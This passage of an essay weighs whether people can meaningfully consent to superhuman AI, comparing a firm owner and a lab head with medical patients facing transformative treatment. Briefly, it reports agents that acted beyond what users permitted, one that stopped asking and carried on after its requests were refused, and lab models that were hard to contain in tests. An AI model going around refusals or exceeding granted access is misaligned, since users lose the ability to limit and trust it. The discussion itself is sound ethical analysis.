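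METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A principal who relied on the published report would have missed these examples.

Anthropic's forecast may be correct, but the main reason for believing it assumes a limit on the system's abilities, which a superhuman system would not have. Even if the laboratory head has predicted the behavior of weaker models well, he can't infer that he will foresee what a much stronger one does. His own system is assumed to be aligned, but he would still need to know whether its successor was, and METR has doubts about the methods developers use to find out.

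According to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far stronger than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say that training should stop.

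An employee who expects a release to go badly is making a forecast, and it could be a good one. Under *Julius v. Klukach*, being open to a bad outcome is also part of appreciating a decision. The laboratory head's difficulty is that his best-informed advisers disagree about whether the danger can be removed, and he may have to authorize the research before he finds out who is right.

### What users understand when they grant permission

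Programmers who use AI agents authorize small actions all day, such as editing files, running commands or opening websites. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they make these decisions and then surveyed 115.

In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents said both. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who understands an agent well may know that its reports are sometimes unreliable. But the figures are self-assessments, and people tend to overrate their understanding. Almost half of the interviewees, who could answer in their own words, described their understanding as partial or said they had none.

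Most of this understanding comes after the agent has acted. About 74% of respondents review an agent's changes themselves, and 67% look at its logs or written reasoning. One interviewee said he understood only the output and what he could observe. Reviewing afterward works well enough when a programmer can quickly undo a bad change, but it would be much less useful to the owner, who has no veto.

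Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a popular agent, approve 93% of its requests. Many of these approvals may be sensible, but an assessor can learn very little from a click about whether the person appreciated what they were allowing.

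Some surprises came from actions the user had permitted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The owner could have the same trouble on a larger scale, since the system would be authorized to do almost anything with the firm.

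Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, partly through their own contacts and social media, and relied on what people said rather than watching them work. People with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to take part. We therefore can't infer from the study how often users in general misunderstand what they approve.

An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action separately, some left the approvals to an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. Most of the actions that went too far had a person's explicit approval. The rules blocked fewer of these actions than either of the other methods. If the owner limits her system with her own rules, she will have to foresee both what it might do and which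 of her rules would stop it.

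## Medical consent to outcomes no patient can imagine

A person can know exactly what will happen to her without knowing what it will be like. Suppose the owner of the firm learns from the system's forecast that in four years she will be rich and nobody there will need her. She can believe this and plan around it but have no idea how such a life would feel. On the imaginative reading, she might therefore fail the appreciation criterion even if the forecast is perfect.

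Medical ethicists have examined this problem more closely than anyone else, because some treatments change patients in ways they can't imagine beforehand.

### How a transformative experience differs from ordinary risk

The debate starts from the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon explain Paul's terms in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023). An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it will be like before having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person values. A transformative experience is both, and Paul's main example is having a first child.

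Ordinary risk is easier to handle. In decision theory, a person rates each possible outcome, multiplies the rating by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

where each *p* is a probability and each *u* is a rating. Suppose a patient rates her present life at 70, and an operation would raise this to 90 if it worked and lower it to 40 if it failed. The operation is worth having if 90*p* + 40(1 − *p*) is more than 70, which means a chance of success above 60%. Even if nobody knows the chance, she knows what she needs to find out.

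If success would be epistemically transformative, the patient can't assign it a value such as 90, even if she learns that success is certain. Paul offers a way around this in minor cases. Someone who has never eaten durian can't rate its taste, but she can rate trying a strange new food, because she has done that before.

This formula doesn't work if the experience will also change the person's values. Suppose a man rates a quiet life at 80 and family life at 50, but would rate them at 40 and 90 after having a child. He doesn't know the later ratings when he decides, and even if he did, the formula doesn't specify whether to use those or his present ones.

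Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon contrast becoming a different sort of person with taking part in a trial of an experimental drug. Nobody may know how likely the drug is to cause nausea, a severe allergic reaction or death, but patients know what these are, and better data would largely solve the problem. Better data wouldn't tell a patient what it would mean to become a different sort of person.

For the owner, bankruptcy is more like a risk in a drug trial, while spending five years with little to do at the firm she built may be transformative. People can at least name the outcomes in Paul's examples, such as having a child, but the owner may be accepting outcomes that nobody can name yet. The medical debate therefore covers only part of what she doesn't know.

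### The case that consent fails

Egerton, a philosopher, and Capitelli-McMahon, who works in plastic surgery, base their examples on real patients. One is a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons explain in depth how removing the cancer and rebuilding the area with skin and fat from the forearm will affect eating, drinking and speaking, and the patient is satisfied with the explanation. Six months after the operation, the patient is very low and resents having had it, but doesn't dispute having been told what to expect.

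Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think operations with outcomes the patient can't imagine put doctors in a dilemma. If a doctor treats the operation as transformative, the doctor has no grounds for choosing what to tell the patient, because the patient can't use information to weigh the options. If the doctor treats it as normal, some amount of information should be enough, but no amount of reflection will reveal how much. They conclude that informed consent is inadequate for these decisions and that doctors should stop treating autonomy as decisive.

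They see overwhelming reason to think these patients have capacity, since nothing suggests an impairment. Their argument therefore supports the case against the owner's mandate only if the appreciation criterion requires her to imagine the outcome, which the usual tests of capacity don't check.

Hofmann (2023) argues in *Undermining autonomy and consent* that serious illness itself, and not only its treatment, can be transformative. It may therefore weaken a patient's ability to decide rationally, which would also weaken the basis for respecting autonomy and relying on informed consent. Hofmann calls this conclusion very uncomfortable and says that such cases are limited.

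The most detailed argument concerns psychedelic therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with a therapist's support. Patients may feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved, and some come away with different priorities. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, describes a trial for people who smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit about seven times. Participants who quit often later counted quitting among the least important effects of the treatment. In a pooled analysis of earlier psilocybin studies, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse.

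Jacobs separates two functions of informed consent. It authorizes the doctor, so that the treatment doesn't violate the patient's rights, and it helps the patient choose what suits her values. Jacobs thinks a well-prepared patient can authorize psychedelic therapy but can't tell whether it suits her values, because she doesn't know what it will be like or what she will value afterwards. Jacobs concludes that fully informed consent is impossible, so doctors can't be required to obtain it.

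That inference is doubtful, since a requirement can be valid even if nobody can meet it. Jacobs's better argument is that refusing treatment can transform people too. Parents of a gravely ill child may have to choose between the child's death and a severe disability, and either could change the parents profoundly. A rule against every transformative choice would leave them no permissible option.

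The distinction between the two functions matters more for the owner. The argument against her mandate is that she can't authorize it, whereas Jacobs's objection is that patients can't tell whether a treatment is right for them. In one of Jacobs's examples, a gambler pays $20 to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has, and is promised a surprise if it lands on one. The bet may be foolish, but the gambler still authorizes it. By that standard, the owner could authorize the mandate without being able to tell whether it was a good idea.

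However, Jacobs thinks medicine demands more understanding than gambling does, because patients are vulnerable and know much less than their doctors. The gap in knowledge is even wider between the owner and the system than between any patient and doctor, so someone could reasonably use it as a first argument for holding her to the medical standard.

### How badly people predict their own feelings

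The imaginative reading assumes that imagining an outcome helps a person judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites many studies showing that most people are very poor at predicting their own feelings (affective forecasting).

In one of these studies, from 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how getting or being denied a permanent post would affect their happiness. They expected a denial to make them much less happy for years. But academics who had already been denied one were about as happy as those who had received one. In another, from 2000, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how long a game's result would affect their mood. Fans who first thought about what else they would be doing that week made more moderate predictions.

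The encyclopedia concludes that requiring people to appreciate how future options will feel risks counting too many of them as incompetent, which would violate the inclusivity constraint. If appreciation required accurate imagination, the academics couldn't have appreciated their own careers.

A defender of the imaginative reading could reply that people only need to be able to picture an outcome, even if they picture it wrongly. The academics could do this, but the owner can't picture an industry that doesn't exist. The cases also differ in practice, because the football fans' mistake was partly correctable and the owner's ignorance may not be.

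But this reply makes the criterion hard to justify. Suppose one owner imagines her future vividly and gets it wrong, while another admits that she can't imagine it. The first would pass and the second would fail, although the second understands her position better. If imagining an outcome often misleads people, it is unclear why anyone's authority over her own affairs should depend on it.

In a 2022 study, Mathony and Messerli found that people predicted their feelings about transformative experiences about as poorly as their feelings about ordinary ones. This suggests that patients facing transformative treatment may be in a less unusual position than the debate implies. It doesn't refute Paul, who denies that an experience's value depends only on how good it feels, and who is also concerned with changes in values.

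### What a patient can know without imagining it

Smith and Sisti (2020), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, propose an enhanced form of consent for psilocybin. A doctor can usually cover the main effects of an antidepressant in a few minutes, but Smith and Sisti want a longer conversation for psilocybin about possible changes in values and personality, rare mental health risks such as psychosis, and the use of touch during therapy. The doctor would tell patients that they may become more spiritual, whatever they believe now, and ask whether such a change would be difficult for them.

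Smith and Sisti worry that an atheist might accept that other patients have felt they were meeting God and still assume he would never take such an experience seriously. This is close to a failure of appreciation on the acknowledgement reading, since he accepts a fact about patients in general but not that it could apply to him. A good conversation could correct this without giving him any idea what the experience is like.

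Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon object that enhanced consent still relies on information, which can't supply knowledge that comes only from experience. They are probably right that no description would let the atheist imagine the change. But their objection applies only if he has to imagine it. The extra information is useful if he only has to accept that the change could happen to him and consider what it might do to his marriage or friendships.

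Villiger (2024) offers another answer in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*. A severely depressed patient may not know what psychedelic therapy will be like, but she knows what depression is like and wants to escape it. She can also understand that personal transformation, a change in her outlook, is the purpose of the therapy and not just a side effect.

Villiger contrasts the depressed patient with one of Paul's examples, a saxophonist who has been blind from birth and could have an operation to give him sight. He values his music and his way of life, and both depend on his blindness. Sight might improve his life, but it might also destroy what he cares about most. The patient has much less that she wants to protect.

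Wanting to escape isn't enough, because a treatment can make things worse. Villiger says that the patient also needs a rough idea of how likely the therapy is to improve or worsen her life, and by how much. One analysis of the trials found that 57% of patients responded to treatment. At two research centers, 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms afterwards, or about three people out of 360. If *G* is the size of a typical improvement and *B* is the size of a typical worsening, the therapy is worth trying when

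0.57*G* > 0.009*B*,

so a worsening would have to be about 63 times as large as an improvement to outweigh it. This ignores people whose lives don't change, and it probably makes the therapy look too safe. If the chance of a worsening were 5%, the share whose values had changed for the worse in the analysis Jacobs cites, the ratio would fall to about 11. Even so, the patient can reason about the choice without imagining what the drug does.

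Paul calls this reflective replacement, meaning that someone knowingly relies on scientific evidence instead of her own imagination. Most people decide against heroin this way. But Paul is wary of relying on it for personal choices, and Jacobs explains why using Paul's example of an offer to become a vampire. Even if no vampire regretted the change, the person would still have to ask whether she wanted to become someone with a vampire's values.

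Villiger accepts that the argument has limits. The trials were small and closely supervised, and they excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. Smokers may be unable to rely on the argument because many don't find their present lives bad enough. Those who came for help to quit smoking and later cared more about something else had apparently not understood what the treatment would mean for them.

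A dispute about abortion offers a broader reply. In *Unexpecting*, Räsänen (2025) responds to Sanne Elisa van der Marck's view that debates about abortion should take into account that pregnancy is a transformative experience. Räsänen argues that if pregnancy is transformative, informed consent to an abortion becomes harder to give, because only someone who has been through pregnancy knows what she would be giving up. Räsänen calls this conclusion counterintuitive and uses it against van der Marck's view.

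The legal scholar Johnny Sakr answers in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025) that the same reasoning would cast doubt on virtually every major life decision, including migrating, changing religion and having chemotherapy. It would also apply to continuing the pregnancy, which is at least as unpredictable as ending it. According to Sakr, the law requires a voluntary choice and disclosure of the material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, but it doesn't require patients to predict who they will become.

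The legal point can't settle whether someone has morally authorized what happens to her. The point about other decisions is harder to answer. If being unable to imagine an outcome is enough to defeat consent, it also defeats consent to parenthood. Anyone who thinks people can consent to parenthood needs a different objection to the owner's mandate.

### Patients, the owner and the laboratory head

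Medical replies often rely on facts about patients that may not be true of someone authorizing superhuman AI. The table compares the two principals with a severely depressed patient who is considering psilocybin.

| | Patient | Owner of the firm | Head of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from people who went before | Trial results and interviews | None from a comparable five-year mandate | Only about weaker models |
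| A professional who knows the risks | A psychiatrist who knows the main ones | Nobody who knows more than an outline | Experts who disagree |
| A bad present state to escape | Yes | Only if the firm is failing | Usually not |
| Effects mainly on the person choosing | Mostly | Her savings and working life, but also her staff | No |

A lack of reports from earlier patients can't by itself rule out consent, because every treatment has a first patient. If nobody could consent without such reports, there would never be any. But neither the first patient nor the first owner can use Villiger's calculation.

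Later owners would have some evidence from earlier owners who were satisfied, but it would be weaker than the evidence from satisfied psilocybin patients. Every patient takes the same drug, whereas next year's AI system may be far more capable than this year's, and it may do something quite different with a bakery than with a shipping firm.

Contentment can also mislead. *Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent* (Lanphier and Fyfe, 2025) discusses the Turnaway Study, which followed people in the United States for five years after they sought abortions. Those who were denied one and raised the child regretted the denial at first, but their regret faded. Lanphier and Fyfe take this to support the idea that parenthood changes people's values. It doesn't show that denying them the abortion was right. Similarly, an owner who is happy after five years may have come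 to like a life she would have refused at the start.

Doctors can't tell patients what a transformative experience will be like, but they know many of its physical and psychological risks and have a duty to look after the patient. The owner's supplier knows less about the risks and has a product to sell. Her best adviser may be the system itself, though it may be unable to describe some outcomes in terms she understands. The laboratory head can consult plenty of experts, and he can at least learn from their disagreement that the risks are unsettled.

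A thriving owner resembles the saxophonist, because she has built her life around the firm and the mandate could take away what she values in it. An owner whose firm will fail within a year is closer to the depressed patient, because she is likely to lose the firm anyway. The laboratory head may want to cure diseases or stay ahead of a rival, but neither is a wish to escape an unbearable life. Patients' suffering is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't make him better able to judge what the research will do to him.

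The pace of change is another difference. Villiger points out that people can reconsider a slow transformation, such as a new relationship, while it is happening, whereas a single psychedelic session can change someone before she can stop. The owner's life would probably change slowly, but she can't revoke the mandate for five years. She might notice in the second year that she was becoming someone she didn't want to be and still have to wait three more years to revoke it.

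### Which replies carry over

Sakr's reply also applies to the owner. Her inability to imagine the outcome is no more reason to invalidate her consent than it is for a couple who want their first child. A critic could answer that the couple, unlike the owner, can learn from millions of parents. But on Paul's account, those parents can only give the couple evidence about what tends to happen, not tell them what having their own child will be like. The objection is then that the owner lacks such evidence, which is a concern about foresight and belongs to the anticipation reading.

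The medical debate therefore weakens the case for requiring people to imagine what an outcome would be like, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring them to foresee what could happen. Prospective parents can foresee years of broken sleep and a large bill for childcare, whereas the owner authorizing superhuman AI may be unable to list the main ways her life could change.

Enhanced consent partly carries over to superhuman AI. A supplier could tell the owner that she may lose interest in the business, that her staff may stop turning to her, and that she may come to want things she now dislikes. It could then ask her which change would be hardest to accept. But this list would be a guess, whereas Smith and Sisti's list comes from what patients reported. The supplier would also have to tell her that the list might omit the most important change.

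Sakr also recommends what Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson call scaffolded consent, in which institutions support people who have to decide under uncertainty. In medicine, this support includes unbiased information, counseling that doesn't push the patient toward an answer, and protection from coercion. The owner could have an independent adviser and time to think away from the salesman. She still wouldn't know what the system will do, but her ignorance would be harder to exploit.

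An adviser should be careful about predicting regret. Lanphier and Fyfe argue that it can help patients to ask themselves whether they might regret a decision, but that clinicians shouldn't raise the possibility. They object partly because clinicians do this disproportionately to women who want an abortion or sterilization. The owner's case is different, but an adviser who told her she would regret the mandate would also be guessing at values she doesn't have yet. It would be better to ask her what she would most hate to lose.

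Villiger's reply does not help the thriving owner, because she has no bad state to escape and no figures to use in place of her imagination. It helps the failing owner somewhat, provided that the mandate can't leave her much worse off than failure would. Suppose she will lose her $2 million firm within a year unless the system saves it. If she has guaranteed none of its debts and has no other money in it, she risks little financially by handing it over. If she has guaranteed $1 million of new borrowing, the mandate could cost her that as well, and she would need to know how likely this was. She can't get even a rough estimate, whereas the patient can get one for the equivalent risk from the trials.

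None of these replies helps the laboratory head much, because they concern what people may accept for themselves. Psilocybin can affect a patient's family too. In the pooled analysis that Jacobs cites, 7% of participants said their relationships had changed for the worse. Still, nobody thinks a wife needs her husband's consent to take part, since she has a right to change her own outlook even if the marriage suffers. The laboratory head can likewise accept that his work may leave him with values he would now find strange. But accepting this for himself gives him no right to change what millions of other people care about, as his new model might.
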